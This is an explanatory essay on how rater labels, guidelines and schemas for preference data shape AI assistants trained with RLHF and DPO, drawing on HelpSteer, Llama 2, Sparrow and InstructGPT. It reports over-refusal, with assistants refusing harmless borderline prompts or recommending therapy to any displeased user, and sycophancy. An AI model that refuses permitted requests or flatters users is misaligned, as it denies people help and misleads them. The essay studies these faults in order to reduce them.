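# Designing and revising the labelling scheme for preference data used to train AI assistants

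## How rater labels become an assistant's behaviour

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model, a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Its developer first trains it on an enormous amount of existing text, which yields a model that can continue almost any document but may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. The developer then trains it to answer requests usefully, in later stages known together as post-training. One of these stages uses preference data, records in which a person compared answers to the same prompt and marked which was better. The best-known way of training on these records is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

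Developers use preferences where nobody can write a test for a good answer. A program can check a sum or run code, but it cannot check which of two short poems about a goldfish is better, an example Lambert gives students in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF. People can also tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write the better one themselves. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the textbook behind that course, treats this as a core reason why the method works as well as it does.

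### One pair, from prompt to assistant

The basic unit of preference data is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers, and a record of which answer a rater judged better. A rater (called an annotator or labeler in some sources) is a person who judges answers for training data.

Suppose a user asks whether cooked rice can go in the freezer, and the developer has the current model write two answers, both correct. Answer A is short. It says yes, and tells the user to cool the rice within an hour and freeze it in a sealed bag. Answer B repeats this and adds that the user should reheat the rice until it steams, and only once.

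The rater's written instructions include the line "prefer the shorter answer if both are correct". The rater checks both answers, finds no mistake in either, and picks A. The developer stores the prompt and both answers, with A marked as chosen and B as rejected. The rater's reason usually isn't passed on, even if the form had a box for it.

"Chosen" means only that an answer is better than the one shown beside it. Lambert notes that a pair can be useful for training even when both answers are wrong.

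The developer then uses many thousands of such pairs to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and scores the answer with a single number. Finally, the developer trains the assistant to write answers that score well. If enough pairs resembled the rice one, short correct answers score higher, and the assistant gradually learns to write them. Somebody who later asks about freezing pasta gets a dozen words and no advice on reheating, even though no rater saw a question about pasta.

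Developers usually collect pairs of answers in rounds, using newer versions of the model to write them. They do this because models differ in how they write, and a model tends to learn more from comparisons between its own answers, or those of a close relative, than from comparisons between another model's answers. Lambert describes a fairly small contract with a data vendor, worth about half a million dollars, that delivers weekly batches over six weeks. The buyer should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches. Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Collection can last long enough for the labelling instructions to change before it ends.

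### From choices to scores

Raters supply choices and the reward model supplies scores, so something has to connect the two. In most systems it is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference between two scores into the probability that one answer is preferred:

$$P(\text{chosen answer preferred}) = \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad \text{where } d = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

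Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer (the winner), $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser), and $r$ the score from the reward model, so $d$ is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected one's. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When two answers have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one. The chance that a rater prefers the higher-scoring answer is 73% when the scores differ by 1, 88% when they differ by 2, and 95% when they differ by 3.

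Training needs a measure of how wrong the current scores are. For each pair it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the choice the rater actually made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(d)$$

Suppose the reward model scores the short rice answer 1 point above the long one. If the rater chose the short answer, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater chose the long one, it is −log 0.27, or about 1.31. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss over all pairs, and the size of each adjustment is 1 minus the probability that the formula gave to the rater's choice. The adjustment is therefore 0.27 for the expected label and 0.73 for the surprising one, nearly three times as large. This is fine when the surprising label is right, but it is a problem when the rater made a mistake.

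If 73 of 100 raters prefer the short answer, the loss is lowest when that answer's score is almost exactly 1 higher than the other's. In general, the best difference is the logarithm of the odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the share of raters who chose the first answer. For a single pair that many people judged, the score difference only reflects how the votes split. The reward model is useful because it predicts such differences for prompts and answers that nobody labelled. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the probabilities, so a score of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with the score of another answer to the same prompt.

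The formula assumes that one number per answer is enough. If A leads B by 1 point and B leads C by 1 point, then A must lead C by 2, and 88% of raters should prefer A to C. Lambert lists the ways in which real preferences break the assumptions behind a single score. They drift during and after labelling, they depend on context and framing, and on complicated questions they can be circular, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. The single number also combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, and it is affected by the rater's culture and the design of the screen. Lambert thinks nobody can optimise such a number perfectly and there will always be trade-offs. That seems right, and it is also why the instructions matter so much. If they don't specify how to weigh honesty against tone, each rater will decide alone.

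### Two ways to train the assistant

In reinforcement learning against a reward model, the assistant writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No rater takes part in this step. Developers normally add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the scores are only reliable for answers somewhat like the ones raters saw. Without the penalty, the assistant can learn to produce badly written text that the reward model scores very highly.

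Direct preference optimization, or DPO, trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. It keeps the Bradley–Terry loss and replaces the score with a quantity calculated from the assistant itself:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The fraction compares the answer's probability under the current assistant, $\pi$, with its probability under a frozen copy from before this training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The constant $\beta$ sets how close the assistant should stay to that copy. Minimising the loss directly makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

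Reward-model training and DPO use the same preference pairs and inherit the same faults from them, so the choice between the two has a limited effect on the people who run a labelling scheme. With a reward model, they can test for faults before using it to train the assistant. DPO has no separate reward model to test, so faults in the labels first become visible in the assistant's answers.

### Schema, guidelines and label

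Conversations about "the labelling" tend to run three different things together.

The annotation schema is the fixed set of categories, criteria and scales that raters use to record their judgements. For the rice pair, it might be a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better", with a tie in the middle. The rater guidelines are the written instructions for applying the schema, including which criterion takes priority when two conflict. One guideline might be "Prefer the shorter answer if both are correct". A label is the judgement one rater recorded about one pair on one occasion.

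The schema, the guidelines and the labels are easiest to tell apart by what happens when each one changes. If a developer adds a tie option to the scale, the schema has changed, and every older label comes from a rater who had no way to record a tie. If a developer corrects a single label, only that pair changes. A change in the guidelines is harder to detect, because the form on the screen and the columns in the data file stay the same, but a mark for answer A no longer means what it did. Nobody can see this afterwards unless the developer stored each label with the version of the guidelines in force when the rater made it.

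A small change in the wording of a guideline can reverse a label. In the rice example, suppose the people who own the guidelines decide that answers now leave out too much, and they change the line to "prefer the shorter answer if both are correct and equally complete". Only answer B has the advice on reheating, so the two answers are not equally complete, and the same rater now picks B.

Suppose there are 100 such pairs, each with a short correct answer and a longer one that adds something useful. Raters are not perfectly consistent, so say they choose the short answer in 90 pairs under the old line and in 10 under the new line.

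| Labels used for training | Short answer chosen | Score lead of the short answer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 under the old line | 90% | +2.2 |
| 100 under the new line | 10% | −2.2 |
| Both sets together | 50% | 0 |

Adding three words changed the score difference by 4.4 points. The last row is the most worrying because it shows that if a developer pools the two sets, the extra advice has no effect on the reward model's scores, which neither version of the guidelines specified.

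The same line has a second problem. The reward model is trained on prompts, answers and choices, not on the guidelines, so it can learn the condition "if both are correct" only from pairs in which a longer correct answer beat a shorter wrong one. If the data contains few such pairs, the simplest pattern that fits the labels is that shorter is always better, and the reward model may well score a short wrong answer above a longer correct one, even if every rater followed the instructions exactly. Each rule in the guidelines therefore needs pairs in the data that test its conditions.

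Labels also reflect preferences that no guideline mentions. Lambert gives the example of sycophancy, where an answer flatters the user or agrees with their stated beliefs at the expense of the truth. Raters, like other people, enjoy being agreed with, and developers often don't think to include sycophancy in the criteria they give raters.

### What the work looks like in 2026

Outsiders seldom see guidelines in use. The buyer and the vendor of the data agree on them after signing a contract, and according to Lambert they normally never leave the lab. In a recent exception, *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media on 14 September, described leaked internal documents from OpenAI. Under the internal codename Project Lily, the company pays hundreds of contractors to read real users' conversations with ChatGPT and judge its replies.

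A contractor selects a task in a dashboard and goes through three steps:

1. Read the user's prompt, which can include a whole conversation.
2. Summarise what the user seems to be asking ChatGPT to do.
3. Rate and critique a set of ChatGPT-generated responses to the prompt.

The middle step is sensible because raters who disagree about an answer have often read the request differently, and a written summary makes it possible to distinguish this from a disagreement about quality. The third step produces ratings of several answers, whereas the rice example had one choice between two. A developer can easily turn ratings into pairs by setting the highest-rated answer against a lower-rated one, as the UltraFeedback team did with its public dataset.

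The leak shows all three layers. The rating system is the schema, the instruction guides are the guidelines, and each contractor's rating is a label. According to one of the guides, an excellent response shows an understanding of what the user intends, gives useful and accurate help, and has a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other documents that Cox saw show contractors training ChatGPT not to anthropomorphize itself, which means talking as though it were a person, and not to be sycophantic. Sycophancy is a sensitive issue for OpenAI after lawsuits that link its overly flattering GPT-4o model to users' suicides.

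Raters applying those instructions have to decide what "appropriately" means. For example, a user writes that they have quit their job to sell candles and asks for help with a price list. One reply opens with congratulations, and another goes straight to the prices. The quoted sentence alone doesn't settle whether the first reply is warm or sycophantic, so two careful contractors could rate the pair in opposite directions. If they did, the reward model would learn roughly nothing about congratulations from their labels, for the same arithmetical reason as in the last row of the table.

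Above the prompt, contractors also sometimes see a summary of the user's past ChatGPT use, which in some cases includes where the person may live. The dashboard leaves out usernames. OpenAI filters personal information out of conversations but acknowledges that some gets through, and one guide tells contractors to escalate such tasks. The summary can help raters judge more accurately what the user wants, but a reward model trained only on the prompt and answers would lack the context they relied on. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that Anthropic has people review chats from users who opt in, and that Google's Gemini carries a notice that humans review some saved chats.

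Developers need to know how a label was produced to judge how far to trust it. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that several of the thousands of contractors helping to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for having AI do the work. Developers do use AI graders, language models that apply written rules to answers in place of a rater, but they can do so deliberately and with checks. When a contractor secretly pastes the task into a chatbot, the data file records the label as a person's judgement, although it came from a model the developer did not choose, following instructions that were not recorded.

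## Choosing what raters judge and how they record it

For the two rice answers, the rater recorded only which one was better. The developer could also have asked for separate scores for accuracy and length, or a yes or no on whether each answer broke a food-safety rule. Developers have to decide what to ask before they collect data, because later analysis can't recover judgements that raters never made.

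### One overall choice

In the simplest schema, raters judge which answer is better overall. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) is a recent public example from the chip maker NVIDIA, whose HelpSteer series Lambert considers the largest recent release of human preference data. It contains 40,476 pairs covering general requests, science and engineering, code, and 13 languages other than English. Raters marked which answer was better and by how much, and gave a reason in a sentence or two.

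When raters choose the better response overall, they can consider qualities that nobody listed in advance. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, where creativity, pace and plot all matter. But the label doesn't show how each rater weighed these qualities. A rater who prefers a friendly answer with a small mistake to a curt but correct one records the same kind of label as a rater with the opposite preference.

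A cheap judgement also leaves money for more prompts. In *Llama 2* (2023), the report on its family of openly released models, Meta gives this as its main reason for using simple comparisons, of which it collected about 1.4 million.

### Separate sets for helpfulness and harm

Developers most often treat helpfulness and safety as separate criteria because the two can conflict, as when an assistant avoids harm by refusing every request but helps no one. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), researchers at Anthropic, the developer of Claude, collected a dataset for each. In the helpfulness conversations, crowdworkers asked the model for help and chose the more helpful of two answers at every turn. In the harmlessness conversations, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful, which is called red teaming, and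 chose the more harmful answer. This produced about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons. The researchers mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and later found that crowdworkers agreed with the researchers on only about 63% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

With two separate datasets, a developer can decide later how to mix them. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic trained one assistant on the helpfulness data alone and another on both sets. A single dataset of overall choices would not have allowed this, because each label would already have combined the two criteria in unknown proportions.

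Asking crowdworkers to pick the more harmful answer turned out to be a mistake. The labels were easy to use, since a developer can treat the other answer as the preferred one. But each conversation continued from the answer the crowdworker had picked, so it kept moving towards harm, and after the first turn the data contained hardly any good replies to difficult requests. Many of the early assistants gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure.

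The researchers argue that "I can't answer that" is easy to learn and already close to the least harmful reply possible, so the models learned from the data what to avoid but not what a good reply looks like. The researchers had hoped for what they called hostage negotiation, in which the assistant explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the person out of it. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly fixed the problem, and they advise other developers to have raters choose the better answer instead. I think their diagnosis is plausible but not yet demonstrated, since Anthropic had not collected the data the other way round for comparison. The alternative also has a drawback, because in early trials crowdworkers who had to provoke harm and then pick the least harmful reply sometimes got confused and mislabelled pairs.

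Meta's raters picked the safer answer. They also recorded whether each answer was safe at all, which turned out to be informative:

| Safety pairs in Llama 2 | Share |
|---|---|
| Only the preferred answer is safe | 18% |
| Both answers are safe | 47% |
| Both answers are unsafe | 35% |

In more than four-fifths of the pairs, raters were not choosing between a safe answer and an unsafe one. Without the extra label, bomb-making instructions preferred over a worse set would be recorded in the same way as any other preferred answer.

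Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. On held-out helpfulness pairs, the helpfulness model agreed with raters 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. The gap was smaller on safety pairs, where the safety model agreed 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%, perhaps because the helpfulness model was also trained on a good deal of safety data. Meta thinks the criteria are easier to learn with two models than with one, but these results don't include a single model trained for both.

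Two scores still have to become one before the assistant can train on them. Meta used a switch:

$$R = \begin{cases} R_s & \text{if the prompt has a risk tag, or } R_s < 0.15 \\ R_h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_s$ is the safety score and $R_h$ is the helpfulness score. Only the safety score counts when the prompt is risky or the safety score is below 0.15. Otherwise, only the helpfulness score counts. At that threshold, 89% of the answers the model flagged on the safety test set were unsafe, and it flagged 55% of all the unsafe answers. Because Meta kept the two scores separate, it could have changed the threshold without collecting new labels.

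### Several scores for each answer

A developer can also ask raters to score each answer on several attributes. For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had raters score answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The finished dataset has 10,681 prompts with two answers each.

The main attraction is that developers can change their minds about what matters. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. Answer A covers fresh stains, dried stains and what to do if the first attempt fails, but it recommends hot water, which can shrink wool. Answer B is three correct sentences about fresh stains only. A rater gives these scores:

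| | Helpfulness | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Answer B | 2 | 4 | 1 |

The developer multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. Length gets a negative weight to discourage padding.

| Weights (helpfulness, accuracy, length) | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, −0.1 | 2.9 | 2.1 | A |
| 0.4, 0.6, −0.1 | 2.5 | 3.1 | B |
| 0.7, 0.2, −0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | B |

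The second row gives accuracy more weight, and the third penalises length more heavily. Either change reverses the order without a rater having to look at the pair again. With these scores, A wins whenever the weight on helpfulness is greater than the weight on accuracy plus the size of the length penalty.

Now suppose the rater had recorded only "A is better". The developer would know that A came out ahead under the weights the rater had in mind, but wouldn't know the weights or the scores. If the developer later decided that accuracy should count for more, some of its old labels would be wrong, and it couldn't tell which without showing raters the pairs again.

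Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used this freedom to pick winners among newly generated answers. They combined predicted scores as 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence, and left out the other two attributes. They chose these weights because the weights best separated good from bad answers on a public benchmark. This is convenient, but it bases a policy decision on benchmark performance. A year later, *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) used the same scores to define many different targets and test how well models could steer towards each, although the scores had not been collected for that purpose.

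In practice, reweighting often changes less than the jumper example suggests. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.943, so an answer that scored high on one nearly always scored high on the other. Changing the balance between them can reorder only the few pairs where the two scores favour different answers. But verbosity had a correlation of just 0.06 with helpfulness, so the length scores contain information that the helpfulness scores don't, and adding or removing a length penalty can make a real difference.

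Raters also found some attributes harder to agree on. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, where 0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect, and large disagreements count for more than small ones. After all their filtering, it was 0.79 for both helpfulness and correctness but only 0.43 for coherence. This is probably partly because the average coherence score was 3.64 out of 4, which leaves little real variation to agree about. If every answer gets full marks on an attribute, the ratings aren't useful, but they take as much work to collect.

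### One label per rule

Raters who score broad attributes still have to decide what counts as harmful. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) tried to make this judgement more specific for Sparrow, a DeepMind assistant, by writing 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". A rater saw one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it in conversation, and then recorded whether it had. In a separate task, raters gave an overall preference by picking the best of several replies.

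To find out whether specific rules help, the researchers collected 1,078 conversations. In half of them, raters tried to get the assistant to break one specific rule, and in the other half, a general rule against harmful statements. Other raters then judged each conversation against every rule, with two raters per rule. Agreement on whether a conversation broke any specific harm rule was 0.53 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 also means chance agreement, compared with 0.37 for the general rule. The 95% intervals, 0.47 to 0.59 and 0.29 to 0.46, don't overlap.

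The labels also seemed to train better classifiers. When Glaese and colleagues gave a model one rule at a time, it had an 85% chance of ranking a conversation that broke the rule above one that didn't. A general classifier trained on the same conversations reached 77%. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%. This is weaker evidence than the agreement figures, because the researchers also built the two classifiers differently, which may explain some of the gap.

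Specific rules also direct raters' attention. Raters who were looking for harm in general seldom tried to get financial advice out of the model, even though their instructions listed it. Yet at least 19 of the 566 conversations collected under the general rule contained harms that none of the specific rules covered. A schema built on rules needs a catch-all option for such harms, and someone has to read the conversations marked with it and write new rules.

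Many of the raters who picked Sparrow's best reply had never worked on the rules, so they may have unknowingly rewarded replies that broke them. Glaese and colleagues suspect this is one reason Sparrow kept breaking certain rules. If a developer collects two kinds of label, each group of raters needs to know about both.

Judging rule by rule suits machines too, and some developers now have a language model mark yes/no propositions about each answer.

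### Counting the judgements

All this detail has a price, which is easy to work out:

| What one rater records for one pair | Judgements |
|---|---|
| One overall choice | 1 |
| Three scores per answer, as for the jumper | 6 |
| Five scores per answer, as in HelpSteer2 | 10 |
| All 23 Sparrow rules for both answers | 46 |

With 60,000 judgements, a project can collect either 60,000 overall choices or three scores per answer for 10,000 pairs. HelpSteer2 used an average of 3.41 raters per item, which makes about 34 judgements per pair. NVIDIA and its data vendor discarded about half of what they collected.

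These counts somewhat overstate the difference in rater time. Raters spend most of their time reading the conversation and checking facts, so a second score for an answer they have just read takes much less time than a new pair. But tiredness limits how many judgements a rater can make about each conversation. For their large comparison of rules, Glaese and colleagues let each rater judge at most five rules per conversation, and in normal collection they asked about only one.

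### Categories of request

The criteria so far apply to answers. A schema also needs categories for prompts, because whether a refusal is right depends on the request. Developers tend to write a content policy, which sorts requests into categories, and a behaviour policy, which defines how the assistant should respond to each category.

For Llama 2, Meta used three broad risk categories: criminal activity, hateful or harmful activity such as self-harm and discrimination, and unqualified advice on subjects like medicine and law. Raters wrote prompts for each category in different styles of attack, including role play, false premises and deliberate misspelling. They also labelled the prompts by category, so Meta could use a different template for a good answer in each category. The template for misinformation was to refute the false claim first and then give evidence.

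All of those categories describe dangers. If the word "bomb" appears in a dataset only in prompts where raters preferred the cautious response, the simplest pattern for a reward model to learn is to favour caution whenever the word appears. The assistant then over-refuses, meaning it declines requests it should answer.

Meta tested for over-refusal with 210 borderline prompts that looked dangerous but weren't, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack", a sweet. The assistant wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts, even when trained on all the safety data. It refused the borderline prompts much more often, and the rate rose as Meta added safety data. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would have concluded that over-refusal barely existed.

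This is why a scheme needs a separate category for safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. Someone then has to write such prompts, and the behaviour policy has to specify that they get a normal answer. The category also produces pairs in which a full answer beats a refusal, which train the reward model to follow this rule. In a system like Meta's, if the sweet recipe is wrongly given a risk tag, only the safety score counts, and a refusal is a good answer on safety alone. The evidence for this is one small test set from one developer, but Anthropic's therapy-recommending assistants had much the same problem.

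### Choices, rankings and strength

The developer must also decide what response options to give raters. The simplest is a choice between two answers. Raters can instead rank several answers, as they did for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025, *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*). A ranking of $k$ answers contains $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. Ranking takes less work per pair because the rater reads each answer only once. However, the pairs aren't independent, and one misread answer in a ranking of nine can spoil the eight pairs that include it. OpenAI's raters also gave each answer an overall quality rating from 1 to 7. Most developers have since chosen to have raters compare two answers at a time.

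Many forms also ask how much better the winner is. Anthropic's early interface had an eight-point scale, according to Lambert, but the company used it only to drop pairs with the weakest preference and treated all the others alike. Meta's results suggest that dropping them was sensible. The table shows how often each Llama 2 reward model agreed with raters on held-out pairs of its own kind:

| How much better the rater said the answer was | Safety | Helpfulness |
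|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 80.7% |
| Better | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% | 54.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the last row is close to chance. Pairs like that cost as much to label as the others, but the model learns very little from them.

There are two common ways to use strength in training, and both change the loss from the Bradley–Terry model. Let $d$ be the chosen answer's lead in score, and let $m$ be 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The first method subtracts $m$ from the lead, and the second multiplies the loss by it:

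$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(d - m) \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(d)$$

Suppose a rater marked an answer "much better" and the reward model already scores it 2 points above the other answer. The ordinary loss makes an adjustment of 0.12. The margin version makes one of 0.73, because the lead is still below the 3-point margin. The scaled version makes one of 0.36, as if the pair appeared in the data three times. Meta used margins (with its own values for $m$) and found that they helped its helpfulness model most on clearly different answers. NVIDIA later compared both methods and got a gain only from scaling.

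Strength labels depend on who gives them. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters from the vendor Scale AI most often chose "better", while raters from a second vendor, Translated, mostly chose labels near the middle of the scale. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgements, though Translated's prompts may also have been easier, which would make the answers more alike. Either way, if a developer multiplies the loss by strength, Scale AI's pairs will count for more than Translated's.

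### Ties, invalid pairs and skips

A tie option lets raters say that they see no difference. Many developers leave it out because they fear raters will use it to avoid thinking. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) gave this reason for offering six preference strengths and no tie when they collected preferences on the HelpSteer2 answers. When they averaged the raters' choices, 22% of pairs still came out tied at zero, and they removed those pairs before training.

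They could do this because at least three people had judged most pairs. With only one rater per pair, a forced choice between equal answers looks like a real preference. Such labels roughly cancel out over many pairs if raters pick at random, but not if a rule tells them how to break ties. NVIDIA's guidelines, for example, told raters to prefer the shorter of two answers that were tied in every other way. Pairs where raters had no preference can then teach the reward model to prefer short answers. That may be desirable, but the developer should know that the data can have this effect.

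Asking raters to pick a winner makes little sense when both answers are terrible. NVIDIA's form had a "neither response is valid" option, and for HelpSteer3-Preference the team dropped every pair that even one rater had marked this way. Sparrow's developers instead used such marks in training, teaching the preference model to give negative scores when a rater said that all the replies were poor. Bradley–Terry scores normally have no fixed zero point, so this helped give negative scores a consistent meaning of "bad" across different prompts.

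Raters also need a way to skip items. NVIDIA told its raters to skip any item with personal information in it, and some skipped items they felt unable to judge. Sparrow's raters could skip upsetting rules without penalty, and DeepMind limited how much data it collected on sensitive topics. This treated raters decently but left gaps in the data. Sparrow failed to improve on five rules, covering stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, and medical and legal advice. DeepMind had collected less data for all five, which Glaese and colleagues list among the likely causes. Since raters don't skip at random, developers should count skips separately for every category. They may also have to revise the skip option, as Google did with its skip rule.

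### Are preferences better than ratings?

Two studies from 2025 each found little support for developers' long-held assumption that people are more reliable when they compare two answers than when they score each one.

In the HelpSteer2-Preference study, raters scored both answers on the five attributes and then said which they preferred. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of label, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The models trained on ratings predicted the scores directly. Wang and colleagues tested the models on RewardBench, a public set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A model's result is the percentage of pairs it orders correctly, averaged over four categories.

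| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Ratings on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0 |
| Preferences without strength | 91.5 |
| Preferences with strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Preferences scaled by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then scaled preferences | 93.7 |

The best ratings model and the best preference model are 0.3 points apart. With fewer than 3,000 test pairs, chance can produce differences of around half a point, so neither is clearly better. Leaving out preference strength made a bigger difference than switching formats. The four extra attributes didn't improve the overall result, so collecting them only to improve accuracy may not be worthwhile.

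NVIDIA also used the reasons raters wrote to train models that write a justification before naming the better answer. The best of these models scored 88.1, while a model trained only to name the better answer scored 90.0. At this scale the reasons made poor training data, but they still help people understand a label.

NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference reported that RewardBench no longer distinguished between the best reward models, since several scored above 95%, and that some of its pairs contained cues that gave away which response was better. In the mathematics pairs, for example, right and wrong answers were formatted differently. The exact order of the rows above therefore deserves little weight.

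Dsouza and Kovatchev looked at agreement between raters instead. They took 720 pairs from Anthropic's data, half from the helpfulness set and half from the harmlessness set, and recruited 33 raters from a graduate computer science course. In one task, raters scored single answers from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose one of two answers, or neither, and said how large the difference was. Each rater did both tasks on the same material at different times, with the items reshuffled. Two raters judged each item.

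| | Ratings | Preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa on the full scale | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Same view of which answer is better | 54% | 59% |
| Same view, or at least one saw no difference | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa on which answer is better | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The researchers found no evidence that preference labels were higher quality. The study was small, and they deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions, so detailed guidelines might favour one format over the other. Agreement between raters also doesn't guarantee quality, because two raters can make the same mistake.

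More surprisingly, their raters were often inconsistent with themselves. A rater who gives one answer a 4 and another a 2 should also prefer the first in a direct comparison. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) calls this feedback consistency. Dsouza and Kovatchev's raters were consistent on only 60% of pairs, although they chose opposite winners on just 12%. The correlation between the two kinds of label was 0.55, compared with 0.90 in NVIDIA's data.

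Some of that gap must come from averaging and filtering, which remove a lot of noise from NVIDIA's labels. But NVIDIA's raters also gave their preference right after scoring the same two answers, so they were probably reluctant to contradict their scores. I suspect this made the two formats look more alike in NVIDIA's comparison than they would have if separate raters had given the scores and the preferences.

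For most developers, the practical difference between ratings and choices is what they can do with the labels afterwards. Ratings allow a fixed cut-off, such as throwing out every answer below 2, and a developer can turn them into choices, though this loses information. When the HelpSteer2 team made pairs from its helpfulness ratings, it had to discard nearly three in ten because both answers had the same score. In the later preference data, raters consistently favoured one answer in 45.5% of these equal-scoring pairs. Choices can't be turned into ratings, because a choice between two answers doesn't show whether either was any good.

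## Writing the instructions and ranking the criteria

The schema limits what raters can record but doesn't set out how they should choose. If the guidelines don't either, raters will follow their own unwritten rules, and the developer will train the assistant on a mixture of them.

### What a usable guideline contains

The instructions that OpenAI released with InstructGPT are a rare public example of labelling instructions. OpenAI wrote this version for the model's final evaluation, whereas the raters who labelled its training data had put helpfulness first.

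The instructions begin by defining the three criteria. A helpful answer does what the user intended and helps with the task. A truthful answer is accurate and doesn't mislead. A harmless answer doesn't hurt people, property or important institutions. Each definition comes with examples that clarify cases it leaves open. OpenAI told raters to reward answers to the question the user meant to ask, even if the user typed something slightly different. If a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, OpenAI counted a reply that the reason is unclear as misleading, even though it might seem cautious, because a truthful answer has to reject the premise that she went to jail.

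Next comes an order of priority. For most tasks, truthfulness and harmlessness outrank helpfulness. There is one exception, in which raters should prefer the more helpful answer if all of these conditions hold:

1. It is much more helpful than the other answer.
2. It is only slightly less truthful or harmless.
3. The task doesn't seem to be in a high-stakes domain, such as medical or legal advice, therapy or loan applications.

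This rule doesn't cover some pairs, such as two answers that are about equally helpful where one is untruthful and the other is harmful. Raters should then give the lower rank to the one more likely to hurt the end user, or record a tie if they can't tell. For other borderline cases, OpenAI told them to imagine that a customer assistant was helping them with the task, and to pick the answer they would rather get from that assistant.

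Raters also need someone to ask when the written rules don't cover a case. InstructGPT's researchers answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave* describes weekly meetings at which the company answered reviewers' questions and clarified its guidance. These answers need to go into the guidelines. Otherwise raters who missed a meeting will follow different rules from those who attended.

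Guidelines can be much more mechanical than this. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) give a simplified OpenAI rule for scoring answers from 1 to 7 when the assistant should refuse outright. A short apology with a statement that the assistant can't help gets 7. The rater deducts a point for each undesirable quality, such as judgemental language, and gives a 1 to any refusal that contains disallowed content. A refusal that lectures the user and then changes the subject would get 5. Two raters could hardly disagree by much, but OpenAI could write this rule only because it already knew what it wanted a refusal to look like, and nobody could write a similar one for poems.

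### The InstructGPT rule applied to one pair

Suppose a user asks when to plant tulip bulbs and how deep. Answer A says to plant them in autumn, at a depth of about three times the bulb's height, with the pointed end up. It also falsely claims that tulips first grew wild in the Netherlands. Answer B says only "Plant them in autumn, before the ground freezes."

A rater would work through the rule like this:

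1. Neither answer is harmful. A contains a false statement and B doesn't, so B wins unless the exception applies.
2. A is much more helpful, because B ignores half the question.
3. A is only slightly less truthful, because its mistake has no effect on how the user plants the bulbs.
4. Gardening isn't a high-stakes domain.
5. All the conditions hold, so the rater picks A.

Small changes to the example reverse the result:

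| Change | Condition that fails | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | A |
| B also gives the correct depth | A is much more helpful | B |
| A's mistake is about the depth | A is only slightly less truthful | B |
| The question is about a medicine dose, and A's mistake is about who invented the drug | The task isn't high-stakes | B |

The last result looks odd because a mistake about a drug's history hurts nobody. OpenAI hedged the rule with "in most cases" and told raters to use their best judgement, so a confident rater might still pick A. But a strict condition has an advantage in medicine because raters don't have to decide which mistakes matter, and many of them would be bad at deciding that.

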